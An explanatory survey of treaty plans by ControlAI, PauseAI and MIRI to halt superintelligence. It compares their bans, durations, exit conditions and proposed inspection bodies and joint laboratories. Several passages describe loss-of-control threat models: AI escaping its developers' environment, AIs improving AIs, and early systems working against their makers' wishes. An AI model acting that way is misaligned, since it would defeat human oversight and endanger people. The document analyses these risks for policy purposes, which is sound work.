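# Treaty plans by AI campaign groups for halting superintelligence

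## The campaign groups and the documents they wrote

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies say they aim to build it, but some researchers think that a system built with today's methods would escape human control and might kill everyone. Since 2023, several campaign groups, including ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have published plans for an international treaty to prevent superintelligence from being built. These three groups all want a halt, meaning an internationally enforced stop to AI development that moves towards superintelligence, while existing and specialised AI stays in use. They differ on much else, including what sort of document a treaty plan should be.

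### The three groups

ControlAI is a nonprofit that tries mainly to persuade legislators. Andrea Miotti founded and directs it, according to the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI asks each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and to license advanced AI. It wants national laws first, then an international treaty once enough countries have acted.

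PauseAI is a protest movement with volunteers in many countries. Joep Meindertsma started it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. PauseAI wants a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The movement is small. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026) reports groups in more than 15 countries, total spending of under $600,000 in three years, and a London protest of 300 people, which it calls the largest on AI safety so far. According to the paper, PauseAI usually leaves policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, which may explain why its page of treaty measures is less detailed than the other groups' documents.

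MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the three. In 2025 its two best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its argument. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The team thinks that could take decades.

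### Why a halt in one country would not be enough

PauseAI (2024) argues that countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long while others carry on. In its *Theory of Change*, the group expects no single company or country to pause at all. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls this a coordination problem. Nobody gains from building machines that go rogue, but AI brings real benefits along the way and no state wants to fall behind its rivals.

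The MIRI draft is part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The report estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without restricting anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

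These numbers are uncertain because they rest on a 2025 comparison by Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, and depend on the followers keeping their speed once they have nobody to follow. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence, so six months might be a large or tiny share of the remaining time. But the argument holds even if the estimate is far too low. If it were tripled, a pause by the United States alone would last a year and a half, and then the race would continue with a different leader.

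A second reason for insisting that every country take part is that a single failure could be catastrophic. The obvious model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1970, which people generally credit with keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and got the bomb, and North Korea left it and did the same, but the world has lived with those failures. In its commentary, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on Yudkowsky and Soares's website for the book, If Anyone Builds It, treats a single superintelligence built by a state outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by that standard a treaty with the NPT's record would have failed.

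These plans depend on the premise that superintelligence would be uncontrollable whoever built it. Someone who thinks the leading country could control such a system will see the same six months as a lead to protect, and there are serious proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents down. Others would have governments build the technology together in one joint project. Scher and colleagues reject both approaches, arguing that nobody knows how to align advanced AI (make it reliably pursue what people want). They acknowledge that they do not defend this claim in full. They rely instead on the weaker claim that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that no other industry would accept such a risk.

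The weaker claim has some survey support, but not a consensus. In a 2023 survey that the report cites, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. That share is alarming, but most respondents put the chance below 10%. A 10% risk is also not enough on its own to favor a halt over a joint project. The case for a halt also requires that a joint project would not reduce the risk enough, a claim about alignment that the report only partly argues for.

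Two of the groups ask for national stops as a first step, even though a national stop would achieve little on its own. On its 2024 page, PauseAI urges individual countries to act "right now", above all the United States or even California alone, since nearly all the leading companies are there. ControlAI wants national bans before any treaty. Da Rui and Fournes say that pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer.

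PauseAI describes one way to reach a worldwide stop without a treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of these firms stopped, the whole industry would too. That seems too strong, because chips already in data centres would keep working, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on tracking them down.

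### The terms a treaty needs

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against data, and post-training adjusts a finished model further. Inference is running the model, as when chips in a data centre compute a chatbot's answer, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. A halt can therefore restrict training and leave existing models in use, which is roughly what the groups want. Scher and colleagues warn that this works only if the halt comes early enough. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, the controls have to cover inference too, which would be more invasive.

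Compute is computing work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The plans use both units, which are easy to confuse. AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. They are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion operations a second at the precision used in the book's draft treaty.

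An example shows how the two measures connect. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning any AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the MIRI draft has the same ceiling for training. At its rated speed, one H100 would need

10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 10^9 seconds,

or about 32 years, to perform that many operations. A thousand of them would need twelve days. (Real training runs fall short of rated speed, so both figures are too low.) A limit on the size of a training run thus becomes a question about who has a lot of chips working together, and chips are easier to find than software. They are physical and expensive, at roughly $30,000 apiece in 2025, and they come through the handful of companies that PauseAI listed.

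A state that has bound itself to a treaty is called a party, and other states are non-parties. A state usually has to ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its full terms. Ratifying means formally confirming, under the state's own constitutional rules, that it accepts the obligations. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to do this. The treaty enters into force when an agreed number of states have ratified it, which Miotti's draft sets at two.

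Verification is how the parties check on one another. In START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their sites and to share missile test data. For AI, verification mostly means knowing where the chips are and what they are running. The MIRI team assumes very little trust between the two main parties, the United States and China. Each will suspect the other of hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would satisfy neither.

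### The documents in order

The first document, *Taking control* (2023), came out in October. In it, Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended worldwide limits on compute and a multinational research institution, a "CERN for AI" modeled on the European particle physics laboratory. In November Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, put the compute limits into treaty form. He borrowed principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and another group's 2023 blueprint for an AI safety treaty.

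The draft treaty has fourteen articles and follows the form of a real treaty. It has a preamble in the usual diplomatic style, names the UN Secretary-General as depositary (the official who receives the ratifications), and makes six language versions equally authentic. It contains much less on enforcement. The parties promise to report large concentrations of advanced chips and to negotiate "in good faith" towards a verification agency, which leaves much of the treaty's substance to be written later.

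In October 2024 ControlAI, by then Miotti's organisation, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those measures. The third develops the science needed to bring powerful AI under human control. ControlAI wrote the plan for policymakers and tried to make it complete because it believed no other plan tried to address the whole problem.

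PauseAI's proposal is a page on its website that the group rewrites from time to time, so citations need to specify the version. The version of 9 October 2024 called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the OpenAI model of March 2023, and for every UN member state to sign the treaty. By the version of 4 February 2025, which survives on a mirror site, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from the headline and asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. It had also added a passage on how to get to a treaty, in which it complained that the international AI summits had so far produced nothing legally binding. A further revision was online by April 2026, when a third-party database quoted it. In that version, PauseAI (2026) names the proposed agency and lets a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system.

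MIRI's work came out in quick succession. Its governance team had already published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which argued for building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal machinery for restricting dangerous AI, and said this would lead to a coordinated halt. On 27 August 2025 a member of the team gave a talk on a possible treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), and warned that the content might change. The book's website then offered a full "Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence", with a commentary on each article and a section on historical precedent.

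On 18 November MIRI announced the report by Scher and colleagues, which contains its own draft of fifteen articles. The two drafts have much in common, including much of the wording of the opening article, but the governing body changed from a council of fifteen states in the website's draft to one that starts with two, the United States and China, in MIRI's.

Follow-up posts within the week covered the compute thresholds, covert projects and the coalition as a kind of defensive alliance. MIRI published its short summary on 12 May 2026, and on 15 July Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI. That version is sixteen pages long, compared with more than fifty for the full report.

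### How close each comes to a treaty

| Document | Date | Authors | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | November 2023 | Miotti | Treaty text; agency left to later talks | 14 articles |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | ControlAI | Institutional plan | Three phases |
| PauseAI proposal | Versions of October 2024, February 2025 and 2026 | PauseAI | List of demands | One web page |
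| Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence | 2025 | If Anyone Builds It | Treaty text with commentary; annexes open | More than a dozen articles |
| MIRI draft | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Treaty text with commentary and appendices | 15 articles, over 50 pages |

A diplomat could use these documents in different ways. PauseAI's page would serve as an agenda for a first meeting. It states what the treaty should achieve and lists ways to check compliance, but it contains no obligations in legal language. Da Rui and Fournes would probably not mind this description, since they argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of policy options. *A Narrow Path* goes further by working out which institutions to set up and in what order, but lawyers would still have to turn it into treaty articles.

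The remaining three are written as treaties, and the two from 2025 are by far the most complete, though they also have gaps. The draft on the book's website leaves many details to annexes (technical attachments to a treaty), most of which the authors did not write. For instance, a bracketed note in the definition of AI chips says that an annex would have to define them more precisely. The authors justify these gaps by citing the NPT, which also left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

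That defence is good for inspection routines but weaker for definitions, because several articles apply only to what counts as an "AI chip". The paper partly avoids this problem by measuring the total capacity of a group of chips of any type and putting large groups under monitoring. It also states, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law", and describes its numerical limits as guesses that need further study.

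The MIRI draft attaches notes and precedents to each article and includes appendices on first steps, adopting the agreement in stages, and locating existing chips. MIRI, too, expects negotiators to change the numbers. It describes the text as an example and acknowledges in the abstract that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

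## What each plan bans, for how long, and what would end the ban

Each plan bans earlier steps that are easier to recognise than superintelligence itself, because a ban on superintelligence alone would be close to useless. Nobody has built one, and nobody knows how much more progress it would take. On the groups' own premise, a government that waited for proof that a company had succeeded would act too late. What a plan bans determines how much ordinary AI work it also restricts.

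### What each plan forbids

Phase 0, the first phase of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, sets four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs. No AI may be able to break out of the environment its developers run it in. Nobody may build an "unbounded" AI, one whose abilities its developers cannot limit in advance. Governments must also cap the general intelligence of AI systems so that none becomes superhuman at general tasks.

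Only the cap on general intelligence directly concerns superintelligence. The other bans cover ways of losing control of AI or reaching superintelligence sooner than planned. If AIs could improve AIs, each generation might build a better one faster than regulators could react. Rules about a data centre would be pointless if an AI could copy itself out of it. A cap on ability would do little if nobody could tell what a system can do until it is running.

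One critic objected to the rule against AIs improving AIs, arguing that it covers few dangers that the other conditions miss, and that governments would find it either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning programs that a computer arrived at through mathematical optimisation rather than code that people wrote. That exempts most ordinary software, but nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system, because training a neural network is mathematical optimisation. Scher and colleagues note that by 2025 some big technology companies were claiming that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. If some of that code goes into training new models, a strict reading of ControlAI's rule would ban a normal way of working at AI companies, while a loose reading that exempted coding assistants would allow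 the activity that might start a runaway loop of AIs improving AIs.

The MIRI draft has a broader promise and a more mechanical test. In Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", not to seek to do so, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The parties also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Scher and colleagues chose this wording to guard against accidents. Their precedent for banning a technology before it becomes a threat is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people. That protocol would not stop someone from testing such a laser or making one by mistake, and with superintelligence a single mistake might be disastrous. They also want the halt to take effect before anyone builds human-level systems that could automate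 AI research, since those might quickly produce something far more capable.

Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman abilities that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is narrower than the usual definition and focuses on the ability that worries MIRI, but no inspector could apply it. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so a developer could always claim that its model fell short.

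To avoid having to prove intent, Scher and colleagues add a presumption. The parties "shall" assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency. Inspectors then need to establish only those two facts, not the developer's motive. They could not infer the motive from the training, because a company that wants superintelligence and a company that wants a better chatbot both train larger general models.

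The drawback is that a developer's purpose no longer matters. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning a finished model. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is possibly too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. The law would treat a drug company that trained a very large protein model without permission as trying to build a superintelligence, and would treat a laboratory that adjusted an old chatbot too heavily the same way. Article II has no clause that lets them prove otherwise. This presumption matters because the draft allows parties to use force, as a last resort, against work aimed at superintelligence.

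The agency can soften this by granting exemptions in advance. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates, and an exempted project may exceed the ceiling on training. The protein model would probably go ahead if its makers asked first. In practice, the presumption works like a licensing rule with a very severe penalty. But it would not apply to someone who found a way to build superintelligence with little computing power, because they would break no limit on training. The parties would then have to rely on the untestable definition and the draft's restrictions on research.

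The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal asks states to stop training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and does not define superintelligence. A system falls under the ban if it exceeds a limit on parameters, exceeds a limit on training compute, or is expected to outperform GPT-4. Specialised systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt. The expected-performance test would catch a small, efficient model that stayed under the other two limits. However, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that PauseAI itself acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict and that this test may be hard to enforce.

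A pause at GPT-4's level also stops many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence, and more of them each year. PauseAI's later wording, a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", sets a threshold that rises as AI advances, but a legislator could not tell from that phrase alone where the pause begins.

### Stopping now or waiting for a trigger

ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI would all start the halt as soon as states agreed to it. The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, wants states to sign now and halt later. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in an essay for Time in late 2024, would commit the signatories, including at least the United States and China, to stop any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Until then development would go on. AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that several governments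 have set up to test AI models, would judge when AI had come too close. The idea builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in the journal *Science*, which take effect if an AI system turns out to have a specified dangerous ability.

Under this treaty, a laboratory could still develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the model was low enough. The essay suggests a limit of 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which it describes as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors. This is strict for a single model, which would take about 5,000 years at that limit to accumulate the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite. But the limit applies to each model separately. Fifty models at the limit, with independent risks, would have a combined risk of around 0.1% a year, which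 reaches 10% in about a century. To keep the total risk low, the rule would have to cap the risk from all models together.

A bigger problem is that nobody can measure this kind of risk, so a regulator today could not confirm a figure of 0.002%, or of 2%. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of known parts and from decades of operation, but nothing comparable exists for loss of control. Scholefield and her co-authors, who developed the treaty proposal further in their 2025 paper, write that small changes to the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's test score, and that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI might do harm. They quote the UK's own institute, which has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

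The effect of the conditional treaty depends on who has to prove what. If laboratories must prove safety and no method of proof exists, the treaty halts any system that the institutes think might be dangerous. The halt may come too late if the institutes must prove danger instead. Scholefield and colleagues report a disagreement on this. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he wants tests that would convince the public, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think that developers should have to offer "affirmative evidence of safety". In the 2025 version of the treaty, developers above a set amount of training compute would undergo audits of their models, security and management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable, which leaves them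 a lot of discretion.

There are good reasons to prefer a trigger. The missing steps towards human-level AI might take a long time, and a pause would deprive people of the benefits of better systems in the meantime. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and doubts that AI threatens humanity's existence, compared the debate to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The Observatory also thinks that many politicians would not accept an immediate pause. States can more easily promise to stop under specified conditions than to stop today, and once they had signed, they could start building the means to check on one another.

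Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a treaty that waits for the danger point is likely to overshoot it. Delay also makes enforcement harder, because AI chips keep spreading and governments that probably have no large secret AI facilities today may build some once they see what is at stake. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing work needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The Observatory's essay uses the same example to argue that states need a framework in place soon, since another such breakthrough might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. But the example also seems to weaken the case for the trigger. The institutes would have only those months to notice the change, agree on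 what it meant and persuade their governments to act, just when the leading country had most to gain by insisting that its system was safe.

Whether to wait therefore depends on how much warning one expects and how large one thinks the risk is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. Anyone who agrees should not rely on tests that researchers generally consider immature. But a person who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller has little reason to give up years of progress, and could get some protection from the conditional treaty while giving up much less.

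### How long the ban should last

| Plan | Intended length | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | Science that lets people build powerful AI under human control |
| PauseAI proposal | "Temporary", but permanent if alignment proves unsolvable | Guaranteed safety and strong democratic control |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Open-ended once triggered | Evidence that a system's risk is very low |
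| MIRI draft | Unlimited, perhaps decades | A decision of the Executive Council |

ControlAI says its measures should be strong enough to secure a halt of at least 20 years. MIRI gives no number. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might also be too short, because alignment is probably hard and it is hard to be confident that anyone has solved it. They add that even if it were solved quickly, governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. An agreement built to last for decades could still end early if leaders came to think that a shorter halt was enough. These are good reasons for a treaty that can last for decades, but they do not show that the halt must last that long, and one otherwise sympathetic reader complained that the paper does not keep the two claims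 separate.

The main argument for a shorter halt is that AI could do the alignment research itself. OpenAI has disbanded its team working towards this, but Anthropic still pursues it. Scher and colleagues doubt it would work, because the first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and systems that are good enough would be more dangerous to create. The first systems would also have to be either aligned already or safely controllable even while working against their makers' wishes, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely.

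The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, favours a slowdown over a long halt. Its essay *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development in place of a race. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would stretch over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Supporters of this approach would keep making AI more capable up to the strongest level that people can confidently control, then put those systems to work on safety. They argue that research needs money, talent, computing power and capable models to experiment on as well as time, and that a long halt would restrict several of these.

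They also doubt that a long halt would last, because governments change over 30 years and a country might pull out suddenly. One supporter reports that such a regime often broke down in war games. This is weak evidence, since war games depend heavily on what the players assume, but the worry is reasonable. Those who favour a full halt answer that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. The central dispute is whether any level of AI is both clever enough to help with the hard parts and weak enough to control. Nobody knows, and trying to find out carries some of the risk that the halt is meant to avoid.

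### Whether anyone could tell that it was safe to stop

PauseAI would let training resume only if developers could guarantee safety. Taken literally, this would make the pause permanent, because engineers cannot guarantee the safety of even a bridge, and PauseAI itself warns that evaluations alone are not enough. On a looser reading, the pause would end when the international agency was satisfied, but PauseAI does not specify what the agency should require. Safety would not be sufficient either, since the group thinks a superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control. When Miotti introduced his 2023 draft treaty, he described a still looser standard, under which the restrictions would last until experts and policymakers were confident that such systems could be built safely.

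Scher and colleagues are more specific, though they leave the details open to debate. Restrictions might end once alignment research had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods worked for superintelligence, and strong controls existed against misuse and proliferation. They would also want a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might add other requirements, such as a plan for unemployment. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues connect the draft to a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people. The statement called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", though Scher and colleagues do not include public consent among their own possible conditions.

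None of these conditions is in the articles of the draft. Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration, and Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend it by consensus, with a review conference every three years. The technical agency can also raise the limits on training or exempt particular projects, subject to a veto by any council member. The halt could therefore loosen gradually without an amendment, although building superintelligence would require the council to change Article I. Since the council starts with only the United States and China, either could keep the ban in place indefinitely, even if the other believed it had solved alignment.

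Supporters of Plan A have objected that this amounts to having no exit plan. Defenders of the MIRI draft reply that it has as much of an exit plan as Plan A does. The draft creates a body that can change the rules and judge the evidence once somebody produces a credible argument that a particular system is safe. They say anything more detailed would be guesswork, and the people who eventually face the decision will know more.

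This is a fair answer to the complaint that the draft contains no test, since any test written in 2025 would probably have aged badly. But it does not address a harder version of the objection, that the halt would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end it. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. With a ceiling on training, researchers would build their years-long record on weaker systems, and they might learn little from it about the hardest problems.

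Defenders can partly answer this too. Safety researchers who needed a larger model could petition the international body, and the draft already lists safety evaluations among the possible exemptions. But if the body approved a series of ever more capable models for research, the halt would start to resemble Plan A. Some defenders accept this and say they see little difference between the two. Under Plan A, though, development continues slowly by default, while under the MIRI draft it stops until the United States and China both agree to a step forward. Some advocates of a long halt hope to end it another way, by using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter researchers can then take on alignment.

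The ban could also end without the conditions for lifting it being met. A party to the MIRI draft may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues describe a case where leaders suspect that a covert project is close to building superintelligence despite the agreement. Those leaders would have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the halt and building it themselves.

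## The international institutions proposed in A Narrow Path

A halt of 20 years or more would have to outlast most of the governments that agreed to it. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* addresses this problem in Phase 1, which would create international institutions to uphold the Phase 0 bans.

An International AI Safety Commission would check that countries follow the rules. A joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do research too risky for companies, and an International AI Tribunal would hear disputes. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in October 2024, Miotti compared the commission and GUARD to the IAEA and CERN. Both developed from a single institution that he had helped to propose a year earlier.

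### The commission

Miotti borrows from nuclear inspection because he thinks AI and nuclear technology pose similar problems. Both have civilian and catastrophic uses, and both depend on physical inputs that are hard to hide, uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons and chips for AI. He also sees a large difference. A warhead does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas companies are trying to build AI that acts on its own. He therefore thinks governments should treat such a system more like a hostile foreign force than a weapon in storage.

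In Miotti's account, the commission would track the world's computing power and check that the Phase 0 conditions hold in every member country. It would also make sure that each country licenses its own AI developers, and it would let countries monitor one another. The nuclear system divides responsibility similarly, with national regulators licensing power stations and IAEA inspectors checking that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

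An exact copy of the IAEA would struggle to enforce an AI treaty against the United States or China. The agency's board has 35 member states, decides most questions by majority, and gives nobody a veto, but it has little power to punish. Its strongest step is to report a state to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. This works tolerably well for nuclear weapons because the five permanent members are the same states that the NPT allows to keep them, so the inspectors spend most of their effort on other countries. The leading AI developers, however, are in the United States and China. If a commission modelled on the IAEA found either country in breach, that country could veto the Security Council's response.

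Miotti told the podcast's host that the IAEA "works pretty well". He also cited the treaty against biological weapons and the widespread bans on human cloning as cases where states gave up something useful. When the host asked how the United States and China would ever agree, he replied that the alternative is for one country to force the others to stop, which between nuclear powers could mean nuclear war. That is a good reason to try an agreement first, but it does not show that a commission could restrain the two countries that matter most. A treaty for AI would probably need a way to enforce it without going through the Security Council.

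Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty relies on national AI safety institutes instead of a new world inspectorate, so it could start sooner. But each institute answers to its own government, which in the worst case is the one the treaty needs to restrain.

### The consortium of 2023

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one institution worldwide should be allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Hausenloy et al. acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition and that some people use it for superintelligence.

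Many proposals at the time would have had auditors examine a model once a company had finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Regulators do not wait for someone to build a biological weapon before they control it. The paper argues that somebody must therefore watch the training itself and be able to abort it, and concludes that this requires a single facility for all such work and a ban everywhere else.

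The ban would work through the cloud companies that rent computing power to nearly all AI developers. Each member state would order its cloud companies to refuse any training run above a set size, and the states would check on one another. A Narrow Path suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP and expects MAGIC to lower it as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. It claims that countries would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already know how much computing power their customers use. That was plausible in 2023 for developers that rent their computers, but less so for those that own them, and A Narrow Path itself says that members would eventually have to control chips as well.

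The laboratory's staff would have orders to build AI as safely as possible, however long that took. They would begin with the largest models of the day, around the level of GPT-4, and look for ways to make them easier to understand and limit. Their first goal would be a provably safe model no more capable than existing ones. They would then slowly move to more capable models, but if they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

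Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons site. The computers would have no connection to the internet. Guards would patrol the building, and scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaking secrets. They could not take similar jobs afterwards. The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

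Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy can work. The US military hid the project's nature from the public between 1942 and 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The Soviets, the one rival who could use it, tested a close copy in 1949. An AI model would be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief who copies its weights has the finished product and needs no factory.

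The United States and China might launch MAGIC with a first group of supporters, but the paper insists that they promise every other country a chance to join. Membership would not give a country access to the research. Because wide membership strengthens the ban but makes secrets harder to keep, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that many states join the ban and only a few people do the most advanced work. The laboratory would choose scientists for their expertise, screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and aim for a broad mix of nationalities. The paper does not specify who would choose them, how member states would vote, or how they would divide the bill. It offers the plan as one positive vision and leaves aside whether governments would accept it.

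*Taking control*, from the same month, gave MAGIC more to do than run the laboratory. MAGIC would also apply the limits on computing power to everyone else. It would regulate companies whose training runs were large but still legal, or certify other regulators to do so. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a system of detection, alarms and emergency powers that officials could use to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills to see how long this took.

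This makes one organisation both the world's only advanced AI developer and the judge of whether AI development is safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it in two, largely because critics argued that a promoter could not be trusted as a regulator. By 2024 ControlAI had made the same separation, which seems a clear improvement. In *A Narrow Path*, its proposed commission inspects and GUARD does the research.

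### The joint laboratory

GUARD would do some of the riskiest and potentially most useful AI development, under security rules suited to military secrets. It could do more advanced research than private companies could. Member states would share whatever proved safe.

Miotti gives two reasons to have such a laboratory. First, states that want the benefits of powerful AI would otherwise be tempted to pursue them alone, and one of them might develop superintelligence by accident or on purpose. A joint project gives them another way to pursue those benefits. Second, he worries about the concentration of power, since whoever controls AI that can automate most work would have enormous economic and military strength. GUARD is supposed to make the promise to share that strength credible.

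The comparison with CERN is only partly apt. CERN's member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each on its council, and GUARD could copy both rules. But CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, whereas GUARD's work would have military value and it could publish only what was safe. CERN also has no monopoly, since other countries run their own particle accelerators, and nobody inspects those to enforce a size limit.

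The need for secrecy also weakens the promise to share. The podcast's host asked whether a country such as Nigeria would really receive the benefits, given that most advances in AI can do harm as well as good. Miotti agreed that they can, and cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He said a stronger version covering most of chemistry and biology could help someone design new pathogens, even if the program never acted on its own. GUARD would therefore release some results openly and others only through restricted channels, such as to member governments.

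That is a sensible answer on safety, but it leaves Nigeria's position uncertain. The most valuable results are likely to be among the most dangerous, so GUARD would restrict them, and somebody would have to decide whether the Nigerian government was a safe recipient. If only governments received the strongest tools, sharing would spread power among states but also increase each state's power over its citizens. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the early benefits to be easier to share. MAGIC would start with specialised systems for scientific problems, such as finding a cure for cancer, and once someone has discovered a new medicine, giving it to one more country costs little. The harder questions about who gets what would come later, when general systems began to produce large profits.

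### A company near the limit

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the 10^24 limit of the 2023 papers. It would apply to its own government for the licence that ControlAI wants every country to require. Before running the model, the company would have to demonstrate that the model would not use forbidden capabilities, which include hacking and automated AI research, and it would not be enough to report that tests had found nothing alarming.

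In Miotti's example of adequate proof, a company guarantees that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model could not work it out from anything else, so regulators can rule out help with chemical weapons. This might work for a specialised model. But a company may want a model that writes software and does mathematics, because customers will pay for those skills, and AI research needs the same skills. It is hard to see what that company could leave out of the data to prove that the model will not do AI research. A strict regulator would probably refuse the licence, and a lenient one would have to accept weaker evidence than ControlAI asks for.

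In Miotti's description, the commission checks whether the country has a working licensing system and whether the safety conditions hold. It would not necessarily rule on the application, so it would learn of a lenient regulator through an audit or another member's complaint. Under the 2023 scheme, MAGIC could have regulated the company directly. Supervision through national governments is more acceptable to states that guard their sovereignty, but it adds a step that can fail.

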